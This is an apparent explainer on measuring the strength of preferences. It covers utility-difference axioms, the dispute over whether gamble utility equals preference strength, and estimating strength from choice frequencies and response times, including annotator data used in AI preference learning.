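People often have some idea of how strong their preferences are but can't put numbers on them. They may be unable to compare some options at all. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, as quoted in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), thought it "very dubious" whether a theory should assume that people can compare every pair of options.

Suppose Omar can't say where B lies between C and A, but he is sure that he prefers A to B more strongly than he prefers B to C. If b is B's position, then 1 − b is greater than b, so B lies below 0.5. (This assumes that his comparison also holds on the scale used for gambles, which is open to dispute.) A gamble with at least a 50% chance of A, and C otherwise, has an expected utility of at least 0.5, so it beats B. Omar therefore knows enough about his preferences to go to the coast at 70%. He should also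 choose the Red package over Blue, since Red is better whenever B is below 0.5.

*Random Tie-breaking with Stochastic Dominance* (Meir, 2016) gives an example from voting. A voter who ranks the candidates a, b, c compares a win for b with a tie between a and c that will be broken at random. We can't tell from her ranking alone which she prefers. We only need to know whether her preference for a over b is stronger than her preference for b over c, not how much stronger.

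Lena's comparison goes the other way, so B lies above 0.5 for her. She should take Blue, and she should stay at home if the chance of sunshine is 50% or less. At 70% the comparison leaves the choice open, but considering other outcomes may settle it. Suppose she ranks two more holidays between B and C, a week at her sister's and a week of decorating, and judges each of the three steps from C up to B to be larger than the step from B to A. The four steps add up to 1, and the step from B to A is the smallest, so it must be less than 0.25. B therefore lies above 0.75, and she should stay at home when the chance of sunshine is 70%.

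### Preference systems

Jansen and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. They define a preference system as a set of outcomes with two relations, one that ranks the outcomes and one that ranks exchanges between them. For example, the second might rank getting A in place of B above getting B in place of C. Either ranking may be incomplete. The ranking of exchanges usually has many more gaps, because choices reveal which outcome a person prefers, but learning how that person ranks exchanges requires hypothetical questions.

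A preference system is consistent if at least one utility function fits all of its comparisons. Someone who prefers A to B, but says that getting B in place of C would be a bigger improvement than getting A in place of C, has an inconsistent one. To check this, Jansen and colleagues look for utilities between 0 and 1 that satisfy every strict comparison by at least some margin, and make that margin as large as possible. The system is consistent if the largest margin is above zero. For Omar the largest margin is 1/3, with C at 0, B at 1/3 and A at 1. The step from C to B is then 1/3, and the step from B to A is 1/3 larger.

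Jansen and colleagues keep every utility function that fits Omar's preferences, so B could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and 1/3 is only one possible position. They treat uncertainty about probabilities the same way. If two forecasters put the chance of sunshine at 55% and 75%, Omar can keep every probability in between.

In *Contributions to the Decision Theoretic Foundations of Machine Learning and Robust Statistics*, Jansen (2025) then compares options by generalised stochastic dominance. One option is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function and probability still possible. The trip's advantage for Omar is p − b, where p is the chance of sunshine. Even at its smallest, when p is 55% and b is close to 0.5, this advantage is positive, so the trip dominates. If the more pessimistic forecaster had said 45%, the smallest advantage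 would be negative and neither option would dominate.

With precise probabilities, this rule reduces to first-order stochastic dominance if nothing is known about strength, and to expected utility if there are enough comparisons to fix the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. Each consistent comparison Omar adds can only shrink the set of possible utilities, so it may settle more choices but never reopens a settled one. The rule can still leave several options. Jansen stresses that these may not be equally good, since we know only that the available information doesn't eliminate any of them.

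### Minimax regret

Ruth has to choose even if neither option dominates. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes a popular method called minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the utility functions that are still possible. Suppose Ruth has said only that her preference for B over C is stronger than her preference for A over B, so B's utility is between 0.5 and 1. If she stays at home, her loss is largest when B is at 0.5, where the trip would have been better by 0.2. If she goes, her loss is largest when B is almost at 1, where staying would have been better by almost 0.3. She should therefore stay, because the worst-case loss is smaller.

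More generally, if B and p both lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit h, she could lose up to h − p in expected utility by going and up to p − l by staying. Under minimax regret, she should go when p is above the midpoint of the range. With only her order, the range is 0 to 1 and the midpoint is 0.5, so on this choice she would act like someone following the median rule. Her maximum loss under minimax regret is half the width of the range, so one comparison of strengths halves it from 0.5 to 0.25.

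The rule's advice depends on how we set the scale. The calculation above put C at 0 and A at 1 for every utility function. If we instead put C at 0 and B at 1, Ruth's comparison places A somewhere from 1 to 2. Staying could then leave her worse off by up to 0.7 × 2 − 1 = 0.4, and going by up to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so she should go. The advice has reversed, although her preferences and the forecast are the same. Generalised stochastic dominance doesn't have this problem, because changing the unit of a utility function never changes which of two options it ranks higher.

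Ruth can often avoid the problem by answering another question. Jansen describes methods for choosing questions that bear on the decision, without trying to fill in the whole preference system. With a 70% chance of sunshine, Ruth can stop as soon as she knows whether B's position is above or below 0.7.

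## Whether preference strength is the utility that gambles require

Ruth can arrive at 0.7 for B in two ways. She can compare changes, and judge that going from C to B is a little over twice as big an improvement as going from B to A. Or she can compare lotteries, and find that B is as good to her as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The first method involves no risk and gives B's position on a strength scale, written v. The second gives B's gamble utility, written u, which is the number that belongs in the expected utility formula. Ruth's two answers happen to agree, but for someone whose answers differed, v would be the wrong number to combine with the forecast.

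Fishburn (1988), in *Expected Utility*, illustrates the difference with one equation:

u($300) = ½ × u($0) + ½ × u($800)

Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed a form of expected utility in 1738, thought of utility as something a person feels about wealth, independent of risk. Suppose a person's utilities satisfy u($300) − u($0) = u($800) − u($300). On Bernoulli's reading, this equation means that she prefers $300 to nothing exactly as strongly as she prefers $800 to $300. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it means that she is indifferent between $300 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $800. Their axioms concern only which lotteries a person prefers, so Fishburn concludes that the axioms don't support Bernoulli's reading.

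### Building the strength scale

Pareto noticed that people can compare changes as well as options. A consumer might know that moving from one basket to a second would satisfy him more than moving from a third to a fourth. Pareto thought such judgements too imprecise for science and left them out. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace what later economists did with the idea. Ragnar Frisch formalised the comparison as a relation in 1926, though without proper axioms. Oskar Lange claimed in 1934 that anyone who can make these comparisons has a cardinal utility function, but his proof was unsound. The mathematician Franz Alt supplied axioms and a valid theorem in 1936.

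Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, list eleven axioms that guarantee a utility scale. Four require complete and transitive rankings, both of the options and of the differences between them. Three more are mostly formalities: the difference between x and y is as large as the difference between y and x, replacing an option with an equally good one changes no difference, and if y lies between x and z, then x is closer to y than to z. Under the eighth, if each of two adjoining differences is no larger than its counterpart in another adjoining pair, then the sum of the first pair is no larger than the sum of the second.

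The other three axioms concern which options exist. First, any two options have a midpoint equally far from both. Second, if one difference is smaller than another, some option between the two that form the larger difference marks off a part of it at least as large as the smaller difference. Third, a finite number of steps of any size, however small, can cover any larger difference.

With midpoints available, measuring is simple. C goes at 0, A at 1, and a holiday M that Ruth considers halfway between them at 0.5. She prefers B to M, so B lies above 0.5. She prefers the holiday halfway between M and A to B, so B lies below 0.75. She also prefers B to two more midpoints, at 0.625 and 0.6875, so four comparisons have placed B between 0.6875 and 0.75. Each further midpoint halves the interval. Suppes and Winet prove that any two functions that reproduce all of a person's comparisons differ only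 in their zero and unit.

The proof requires infinitely many midpoints, but Ruth has only three holidays to compare. Bouyssou and Vansnick's *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque* gives a small example of the problem. Suppose three options have values of either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 1 and 4. The second step is larger than the first in both cases, so both sets of numbers give the same result for every comparison of strength. Yet the middle option lies a third of the way up in the first set and a quarter of the way up in the second. With only A, B and C, Ruth's comparisons can show only whether B lies above, below or at 0.5. Adding options helps, for instance weeks at the coast with one dry day, two dry days, and so on.

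People often score options directly. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, borrow the example of a young doctor who scores five cities where she might work: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. If these numbers measure strength of preference, then moving from Boston to San Francisco is as large an improvement for her as moving from Ann Arbor to Los Angeles, since both are worth 40 points. She may not have had that comparison in mind when she scored the cities, so asking her about it is a way to check the numbers.

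### Building gamble utility

With three outcomes, a single lottery is enough to place the middle one, as it was for Bangkok. With more outcomes, a person's answers about different lotteries must also be consistent. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, consider someone who ranks four outcomes a, b, c and d from best to worst. She finds b as good as an even chance of a or c, and c as good as an even chance of b or d. On a scale where a is 1 and d is 0, these answers put b at 2/3 and c at 1/3. But if she also says that b is as good as a 60% chance of a with d otherwise, that answer puts b at 0.6. If she then has to choose between b and a 62.5% chance of a with d otherwise, her first two answers favor b and her last favors the gamble, so either choice contradicts something she said.

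If a person's answers about lotteries are consistent, they determine her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit, but only if the value of a lottery must be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Baccelli and Mongin point out that squaring the expected utilities, or applying the exponential function to them, leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged.

The exponential version gives each of Ruth's holidays the number w = e^u, so A is at 2.72, B at 2.01 and C at 1. It ranks lotteries by a geometric mean, which gives the trip a value of 2.72^p × 1^(1−p). The trip is still better than B when p is above 0.7, and all her other choices between lotteries stay the same too. But B now lies only 59% of the way from C to A, rather than 70%. Ruth's choices between lotteries are compatible with both figures. She needs 0.7 if she intends to take arithmetic averages, but that doesn't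 make it the true measure of how much better B is than C.

### The dispute over what u measures

When von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory, many supporters of expected utility took u to be the old cardinal utility, newly measurable. Bouyssou and Vansnick suspect that a coincidence in the shapes of u and v encouraged this view. Economists already assumed that each extra franc matters less than the one before, which makes v flatten out, and that people dislike risk, which makes u flatten out too.

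Maurice Allais, a French economist, attacked the identification of u with strength at a conference in Paris in 1952. If u is strength, then expected utility ranks lotteries by their average strength and ignores the spread around that average. Allais thought a reasonable person might care about the spread. By Bouyssou and Vansnick's account, the theory's supporters answered in two ways. Some, including Savage, denied that anyone could define strength without bringing in risk. Others, including Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, replied that u represents preferences between lotteries and v represents comparisons of differences, so there is no reason for the numbers to match. On their view, u already reflects any concern a person has about spread.

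Most economists sided with Luce and Raiffa. In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) list Daniel Ellsberg (1954) among those who stressed that the diminishing value of money and the dislike of risk are separate. They cite William Baumol, who called u "the cardinal utility which is ordinal", for the consensus that u is cardinal in the mathematical sense but is not the earlier economists' index of how good things are.

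Allais never accepted this. He argued that if u existed at all, it had to be the same as v, and he offered several proofs. Bouyssou and Vansnick reject one of them because its conclusion requires an extra condition that Allais had not assumed. So Luce and Raiffa were right that the definitions alone don't make u equal v, though someone could still have good reasons to keep them equal.

### Whether strength has any meaning in choice

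Savage's answer to Allais is a version of an older objection. In 1935, Roy Allen wrote that acts of choice cannot express Lange's comparisons, and that only introspection or questioning other people could support them. Allais had asked people whether they would prefer inheriting 400 million to 200 million more intensely than 300 million to 100 million. Mark Machina said, more bluntly than Allen, that he would respond by asking what the question meant.

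Baccelli and Mongin separate two claims that often appear together: that preferences only rank options, and that choices reveal only a ranking. Allen's objection supports only the second, which is compatible with Ruth having strong and weak preferences and knowing which are which. The objection is a problem for an economist who wants to infer the strength of her preferences from what she buys, but much less of one for Ruth, who can consult her own feelings about the garden.

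Suppes and Winet also try to answer Allen on his own terms. They imagine a housewife who has just received a toaster and a floor waxer. She may exchange the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, but not both. If she exchanges the toaster, that is presumably the larger improvement for her. The two exchanges can also be compared by how much she would pay for each. If she would pay more for the first, it is the larger improvement. This assumes only that she would pay more for larger improvements, not that her payments would be proportional to them.

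These exchanges reveal strength only if the value of one item doesn't depend on what else she owns. Smith and Dyer show how misleading the results can be otherwise. Suppose that, with spending held constant, someone values a life by its quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the square root of its length in years. The midpoint in strength between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1 is 0.6. To find the midpoint by exchange, start from 50 years for each half of the improvement and look for the quality at which she would give up equally many years for both. That quality is about 0.45, at which she would give up 40 years for each half. This correctly describes the exchanges she would make, but it isn't the midpoint in strength. Abdellaoui and colleagues consider all such attempts to derive strength from choice circular, because the independence these attempts assume already amounts to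 cardinal utility.

In *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility* (Wakker, 1984), the evidence comes from bets whose probabilities nobody has stated. Suppose a woman at a racecourse prefers the first of these bets to the second:

- $40 if Comet wins and $10 if he loses
- $20 if Comet wins and $25 if he loses

Suppose the winning payments rise to $70 and $50, while the payments if Comet loses stay the same. If she now switches to the second bet, the advantage of $70 over $50 must matter less to her than the advantage of $40 over $20. Wakker proves that a person with complete, transitive and continuous preferences behaves as if she maximises expected utility, using her own probabilities, if and only if such comparisons never contradict one another, whichever horse they involve.

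This gives differences in utility a meaning in choice, which Allen said was impossible. But the differences it reveals are differences in u. If the same woman says on reflection that the second $20 would please her just as much, the bets can't show that she is wrong about her feelings, only that her feelings and her bets are on different scales.

### Relative risk attitude

Bouyssou and Vansnick begin with a choice between 500,000 francs for certain and an even chance of 1,500,000 francs or nothing. The gamble pays 750,000 francs on average, yet they and many others would take the certain sum. On a scale of preference strength where nothing is at 0 and 1,500,000 francs is at 1, the gamble averages 0.5. If 500,000 francs is at 0.6, preference strength explains the refusal without any additional dislike of risk. If it is at 0.4, the gamble has the higher average strength, so something other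 than preference strength must explain the refusal.

James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed in 1982 to measure that remainder by writing u as a function of v. The curvature of this function is a person's relative risk attitude, meaning her attitude to risk relative to her own strengths of preference. (Economists also use "relative risk aversion" for a different quantity, which depends on a person's wealth.) For amounts of money x, the usual measure of risk aversion is −u″(x)/u′(x), the rate at which the slope of u falls, as a fraction of the slope. If r is the same measure for u as a function of v, the chain rule gives

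−u″(x)/u′(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x) + r × v′(x)

The first term on the right comes from the diminishing value of money and the second from the attitude to risk itself. Someone with r = 0 may refuse many gambles for money, but only because each additional franc matters less to her than the one before.

Take Ines, another friend of Ruth's, who feels that a week at home is exactly halfway between a rainy week and a sunny week at the coast, so that v(B) = 0.5. Suppose her gamble utility is

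u = (1 − e^(−2v)) / (1 − e^(−2))

This leaves C at 0 and A at 1, but u(B) is 0.632 / 0.865, or about 0.73. She should go to the coast only if the chance of sunshine is above 73%. If u and v were the same for her, the threshold would be 50%.

The number 2 in the exponents is r, which is constant in this formula. Replacing it with −2 describes someone who is drawn to spread. The table gives the chance of sunshine that each friend would need, if the positions used so far for Omar, Ruth and Lena are positions on the strength scale:

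| | B's strength | r = −2 | r = 0 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0.2 | 8% | 20% | 38% |
| Ines | 0.5 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Ruth | 0.7 | 48% | 70% | 87% |
| Lena | 0.9 | 79% | 90% | 97% |

With a 70% forecast, everyone except Lena should go if r is −2, and only Omar should go if r is 2. Differences in attitude to risk can therefore matter about as much as differences in how people feel about a week at home.

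### When the two scales coincide

Bouyssou and Vansnick prove that u and v are the same, apart from their zero and unit, if two conditions hold. Every lottery must be as good as some certain outcome, and the certain outcome that a person finds as good as an even chance of two others must lie halfway between them in strength. Ines's preferences violate the second condition by a wide margin, because she finds an even chance of A or C as good as a certain holiday at 0.28 on the strength scale.

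If there are too few outcomes to match every lottery, the condition has to cover four outcomes at a time. An even chance of x or w must be at least as good as an even chance of y or z exactly when the preference for x over y is at least as strong as the preference for z over w. Suppes used this pattern in experiments at Stanford to measure differences in utility, with an event his subjects considered as likely as not. This method can't reveal a difference between u and v, because it relies on the assumption that there is none.

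Sarin's *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* (1982) states conditions for choices whose outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world, like Ruth's choice of cottage. If exchanging one cottage for another would be as large an improvement as some second exchange when the weather is sunny, and also when it is rainy, then she must regard the two exchanges as equally large improvements before she knows the weather. The theory also assumes that her comparisons of differences in sunny weather don't depend on anything the options have in common in rainy weather.

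Ines can satisfy a weaker condition, which requires that if every prize in a lottery improves by the same amount of strength, the equivalent certain outcome improves by that amount too. She values an even chance of prizes at 0 and 1 the same as a certain holiday at 0.28, so she would have to value an even chance of prizes at 0.3 and 1.3 the same as a certain holiday at 0.58. Allais proposed this condition and thought it forced u and v to be equal. But Bouyssou and Vansnick prove that, for smooth increasing scales over money, it permits exponential curves like hers as well as a straight line.

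Bouyssou and Vansnick think that if Ines accepts the axioms of expected utility, and can judge strengths of preference at all, she would struggle to justify a gap between her strength scale and her utility scale for gambles. She might mention regret, disappointment, or the thrill of taking a chance, but every model of these feelings that they knew of violated the axioms. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, a man dining with a friend would rather pay the bill than let his friend pay, but he would much rather toss a coin for it than do either. No assignment of utilities to the two outcomes can put the toss above both, because its expected utility is an average of theirs and so can't exceed the higher one.

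Ines's preferences violate none of the axioms, so expected utility doesn't oblige her to change them, but she will have trouble explaining them. If she says that a rainy week would be so bad that she needs better odds, a critic can answer that she has underestimated how strongly she prefers B to C. If she says that she dislikes not knowing, she is describing something that depends on the lottery as a whole, like the coin toss. She needs a reason for caution that fits neither description. She could say that a given amount of strength matters more to her when things are going badly. It is hard to settle whether that is a distinct attitude or another way of reporting strength, and people who doubt that strength is a well-defined quantity will see this difficulty as support for their view.

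### Putting attitude to risk outside utility

Another way to accommodate Ines is to keep her strengths unchanged and change the rule, as Allais did. His rule, as Fishburn presents it, takes the average strength of a lottery and adds a term that depends on how the strengths are distributed around that average.

Rank-dependent rules, which John Quiggin first axiomatised in 1982, transform the probabilities instead. For a lottery that gives the better of two outcomes with probability p, the value is

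w(p) × U(better outcome) + (1 − w(p)) × U(worse outcome)

where w is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and expresses how much weight a person gives to each chance of doing well. If w(p) always equals p, this is expected utility. At the opposite extreme, Menahem Yaari's version for money leaves the amounts as they are and puts the whole attitude to risk into w. Lara Buchak, a philosopher, has defended a rule of the rank-dependent kind as rational.

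If Ines uses her strengths as U, she should go to the coast when w(p) is above 0.5. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that people typically treat a chance of 2/3 as if it were 0.51, which would put her threshold just under 2/3. So she can be cautious at this forecast even though U measures only strength. The weighting function and her exponential curve lead to different choices for other holidays. People typically weight a chance of 1/3 at about face value, so for a holiday a third of the way up the strength scale, the weighting function gives a threshold of about 33%, while the exponential curve gives 56%.

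Rank-dependent rules never favour a dominated lottery, but they violate the independence axiom. Fishburn cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with 95 respondents. A majority preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If the utility of winning nothing is set to 0, the first preference implies that u($3,000) is more than 0.8 × u($4,000) and the second that it is less, so expected utility can't produce both. A weighting function can, if it reduces a chance of 80% by enough. Someone who finds the majority's choices sensible has a reason to prefer such a rule. Adopting it means giving up the premise that Ruth should maximise expected utility, but it doesn't remove the need for preference strengths, because the rule still needs a source for U.

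### Experiments that measured both scales

Bouyssou and Vansnick reviewed the experiments that estimated u and v for the same people. Most found large differences between the two, and when the experimenters pointed these out, the subjects attributed them to features of the risky situation. Roman Krzysztofowicz's 1983 study, which reanalysed some earlier data, found that an exponential curve could link the two scales in many cases, as the weaker condition predicts.

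This evidence has a serious problem. Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville found in 1983 that u and v differed by about as much as two estimates of u obtained with different questions. The difference between u and v may therefore reveal little about attitudes to risk.

Abdellaoui and colleagues investigated where the disagreement comes from. They interviewed 50 economics students in France individually and dropped three who had not understood the instructions. To measure u, they first offered a choice between a gamble with a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs (otherwise 2,000) and one with a 1/3 chance of a larger sum (otherwise 1,000). They adjusted the larger sum until the student was indifferent, then put that sum in place of the 5,000 francs and repeated the procedure until they had six steps from one sum to the next. Each step exactly compensates for the same loss, getting 1,000 francs instead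 of 2,000, at the same probability, so all six are equal in utility however the student weights a chance of 1/3.

To measure v, they showed two changes on a screen, such as from 5,000 to 6,800 francs and from 6,800 to 14,800, and asked which was more important to the student. The first step was the one from the gambles, and they adjusted each later change until it seemed equally important. The averages for the 47 students were:

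| Equal steps above 5,000 francs | From gambles | From comparing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the five differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.118 to 0.211). In both columns the steps generally grow as the sums rise, so each additional franc mattered less.

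The students might have used the same rule of thumb for both tasks. To check this, 34 of them also compared gambles with certain sums. On average, they valued a 1/3 chance of their own top amount, with 5,000 francs otherwise, at 10,011 francs. Expected utility predicts a value two steps up, at about 11,002 francs, and the difference wasn't significant. It predicts that a 2/3 chance should be worth four steps, or about 18,000 francs, but the students valued it at only 13,329. Under expected utility, the two valuations therefore imply different utility functions for the two probabilities. Abdellaoui and colleagues repeated the calculation with a weight of 0.51 in place of 2/3, which lowers the prediction to about three steps, and the difference was no longer significant.

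If this is right, much of the gap in the older studies may have come from analysts who attributed the effects of probability weighting to u. But the experiment doesn't prove that u equals v. The strength answers were higher at every step, by 12% at the last one. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the students gave too much weight to the first two amounts, which served as anchors. With 47 students and widely scattered answers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The sums were also hypothetical, since each student received a flat 150 francs, and the weighting function came from other studies, not from these students. With one further method, which asked for probabilities instead of sums, correcting for weighting made the disagreement worse.

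The choice between the scales matters in medicine. Health economists measure the quality of life in an illness with direct ratings and with a standard gamble, in which a person compares living with the illness to a gamble between full health and death. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that numbers from both methods are used in decisions that involve no gamble of this kind, such as how to divide treatment between old and young patients. If Ines felt about an illness as she does about a week at home, ten years with it would count as 5 healthy years by her rating and 7.3 by her standard gamble.

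### From strengths to a choice

Suppose Ines knows how strong all her preferences are but nothing about her attitude to risk. Her gamble utility u could then be any increasing function of v. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, u(B) could be anywhere in between, so the strengths would determine only the choices that her preference order already determines. The claim that choice under uncertainty requires preference strength therefore needs a further premise about how u depends on v. Kaufmann and colleagues adopt the simplest such premise by defining strength as a difference in utility and then applying it to risky choices.

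Even a little information about risk is useful. If Ines knows that she dislikes spread in strength, u flattens out as v rises, so u(B) is at least 0.5 and she should stay at home whenever the chance of sunshine is 50% or less. If she also accepts that equal improvements to every prize should improve the equivalent certain outcome equally, a single gamble is enough to find r. For an outcome halfway up the strength scale,

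r = 2 × ln(u / (1 − u))

and a threshold of 73% gives r = 2. She can then convert the strength of every other holiday into gamble utility.

She could also skip the preference strengths and ask herself about a gamble for each holiday. This would be quicker for three holidays but tedious for three hundred, and the French students' answers suggest that the results would depend on the probabilities she happened to use.

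Treating strengths as gamble utilities is often a reasonable shortcut, but not always. Suppose that r is really 2 for everyone and that all forecasts are equally likely, so the average loss is again half the square of the error in B's position. Lena loses 0.002 by using her strength of 0.9, compared with 0.108 if she knows only her order and guesses 0.5. Ruth loses 0.015 by using her strength and 0.069 by guessing. Omar, however, does better by guessing, because his gamble utility for B is 0.38, which is closer to 0.5 than to his strength of 0.2. He loses 0.007 by guessing and 0.016 by using his strength.

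## How preference strength is measured

Suppes and Winet's method requires someone who will patiently compare one improvement with another. Travel companies and AI developers usually rely on strength signals instead. A strength signal is anything recorded with a choice that may indicate how strong the preference was, such as how often people repeat the choice, how long they take to make it, how they rate the options, what they would pay, or how many of them agree. A signal indicates strength only if people produce it in the way the analyst assumes.

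### How often people choose an option

People sometimes choose differently when they face the same two options again, as Gustav Fechner argued in 1860. When they pick the louder of two sounds or the brighter of two lights, they make more mistakes the more similar the two are. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) calls this perhaps "one of the most robust facts in all of psychology". Something similar seems to hold for preferences. In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee estimated people's utilities for money from bets that they accepted about half the time. In the remaining choices, people didn't always take the option with the higher estimated utility, but they took it more often when the difference in utility was larger.

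Louis Thurstone had proposed a model of this kind in 1927. He assumed that the value a person sees in each option varies from moment to moment around an average, following a normal distribution, and that she picks whichever option looks better at the time. If the two options vary independently, the probability that she chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where μ is an option's average value, σ is its spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every option has the same spread, the probability depends only on the difference between the averages. An analyst can then work backwards from how often she chooses x to how far x lies above y.

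In 1958, the economist Gérard Debreu stated conditions under which choice frequencies determine a cardinal scale. The main condition is that, for any four options w, x, y and z, someone who chooses w over x at least as reliably as y over z also chooses w over y at least as reliably as x over z. This must be true if reliability rises with the difference between options on some scale, because when w − x is at least as large as y − z, w − y is at least as large as x − z. Debreu proved that if the condition holds and there are enough options to produce every intermediate frequency, such a scale exists and only its zero and unit are arbitrary. His construction is the same as Suppes and Winet's, but uses choice frequencies instead of judgments about differences.

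Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call a model Fechnerian if the random part of the difference, the noise, has the same distribution in every pair. The Bradley–Terry model is the Fechnerian model with logistic noise, and Thurstone's model with equal spreads is the one with normal noise. The two models give nearly the same results for moderate frequencies. For example, the travel company's customers chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. B is then 72% of the way from C to A on the logistic curve and 71% on the normal curve.

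### Easy choices that matter little

Choice frequencies are unavailable when people judge each pair only once, and even ten choices measure preference strength only roughly. The company's estimate of 0.85 for the difference between A and B has a standard error of about 0.7.

Researchers can ask a language model the same question as many times as they like. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) describes a study that gave a model 10,296 pairs of scenarios ten times each. But even when the model picks the same scenario all ten times, the researchers can conclude only that the difference between the two is probably large. The unit of such a scale also depends on a software setting, because the program draws the model's answers partly at random. Reducing this randomness would make the choices more consistent and spread the scores further apart.

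Repeating choices doesn't help measure preference strength if people find some pairs easier to judge than others. Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, imagine people who are indifferent between expensive trips to Rome and Paris, and choose each half the time. Everyone would prefer Rome with an extra dollar to Rome without it, but perhaps only 51% would choose Rome with the dollar over Paris. No Fechnerian scale fits these choices. If Rome and Paris have equal values on the scale, and adding a dollar to Rome is enough to make everyone choose it over Rome alone, then everyone should also choose it over Paris. People all choose the extra dollar when comparing the two Rome trips because the trips are otherwise identical, which makes the better one obvious.

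Whitfill and Slocum's contrast between a spelling slip and dangerous medical advice has the same explanation. Fixing the slip is like adding the dollar to Rome because it makes a small, obvious improvement to an otherwise identical option. Safe medical advice wins almost every time because it is much better. If 99% of annotators choose the better reply in each pair, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements the same score difference, about 4.6.

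If the noise in a person's choices is asymmetric, choice frequencies may not show which option she prefers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone whose attitude to risk varies and who chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 1/20 chance of 20. She takes the certain payment 60% of the time, but when she prefers the gamble, she prefers it more strongly, so its average utility to her is about 0.05 higher than the payment's. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that she prefers the certain payment. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that without any assumption about noise, choice frequencies never reveal which of two options a person prefers.

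But their example depends on their choice of scale, which gives the payment of 1 a utility of 1 on every occasion. If we instead give the payment of 20 a utility of 1 on every occasion, the certain payment, which is chosen more often, also has the higher average utility, again by about 0.05. Averaging over one person's changing tastes requires a common scale across occasions, just as averaging over different people requires one across people.

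### How long a choice takes

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. The standard account of this in psychology is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until she has enough to choose. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simple version. The evidence starts at 0 and drifts at a rate d, which is proportional to the strength of her preference for x over y, while random noise pushes it up and down. She chooses x if the evidence reaches a threshold a before it reaches −a, and y if it reaches −a first. The noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time. Then

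P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad))

mean decision time = (a / d) × tanh(ad)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as ad grows. (When d is 0, the mean time is a².) The choice probability is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score difference of 2ad. With a at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Drift d | Probability of choosing x | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
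| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 |

Raising the drift from 2 to 3 moves the probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%. She would choose y about once in 56 trials at a drift of 2 and once in 400 at a drift of 3, so it would take hundreds of trials to tell the two apart by choice frequency. The mean response time, however, falls by almost a third. Choice frequency is more useful for weak preferences. Raising the drift from 0 to 0.5 moves the probability from 50% to 73% but shortens the mean response time by only 8%. Response times therefore add the most information, and can speed up learning, when preferences are strong.

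### Caution, reading and personal speed

The threshold a represents caution. Suppose two annotators have the same drift of 1 for a pair of replies, but one has a threshold of 1 and the other a threshold of 2. The more cautious annotator chooses x 98% of the time, compared with 88% for her colleague, and takes 1.93 units of time on average, compared with 0.76. Her preference would look twice as strong as her colleague's on a Bradley–Terry scale, but weaker if strength were judged by speed.

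An analyst can separate caution (a) from strength (d) by combining choices with response times. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out that in the drift-diffusion model, the average choice divided by the average time equals d/a, if a choice of x counts as 1 and a choice of y as −1. Choices alone determine only the product of a and d, but the product and the ratio together determine both. Echenique and colleagues also prove that the ratio stays the same if the evidence starts from a random point instead of 0. Psychologists added this variation because wrong answers are sometimes faster than right ones, which the basic model can't explain.

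In many experiments, people first rate every option, which gives researchers a measure of value to compare with their choices. In *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues avoid this step by estimating utilities and thresholds together from the experimental data.

Recorded response times also include the time people spend taking in the options. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* treats that time as constant for each person. This is reasonable for two prices on a screen, but an annotator may need several minutes to read two long replies and a few seconds to read two short ones. For long replies, the decision time that reflects her preference is a small part of the total. Some people also read and click faster than others, and an interruption looks the same in the data as a hard choice.

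Because of these problems, Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by a single annotator, and use only the order of the times. This removes constant differences in speed between annotators. If the same annotator sees texts of very different lengths, however, a longer time may still reflect reading rather than hesitation, so they suggest that analysts can also group comparisons by text complexity.

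### Response times without a model of noise

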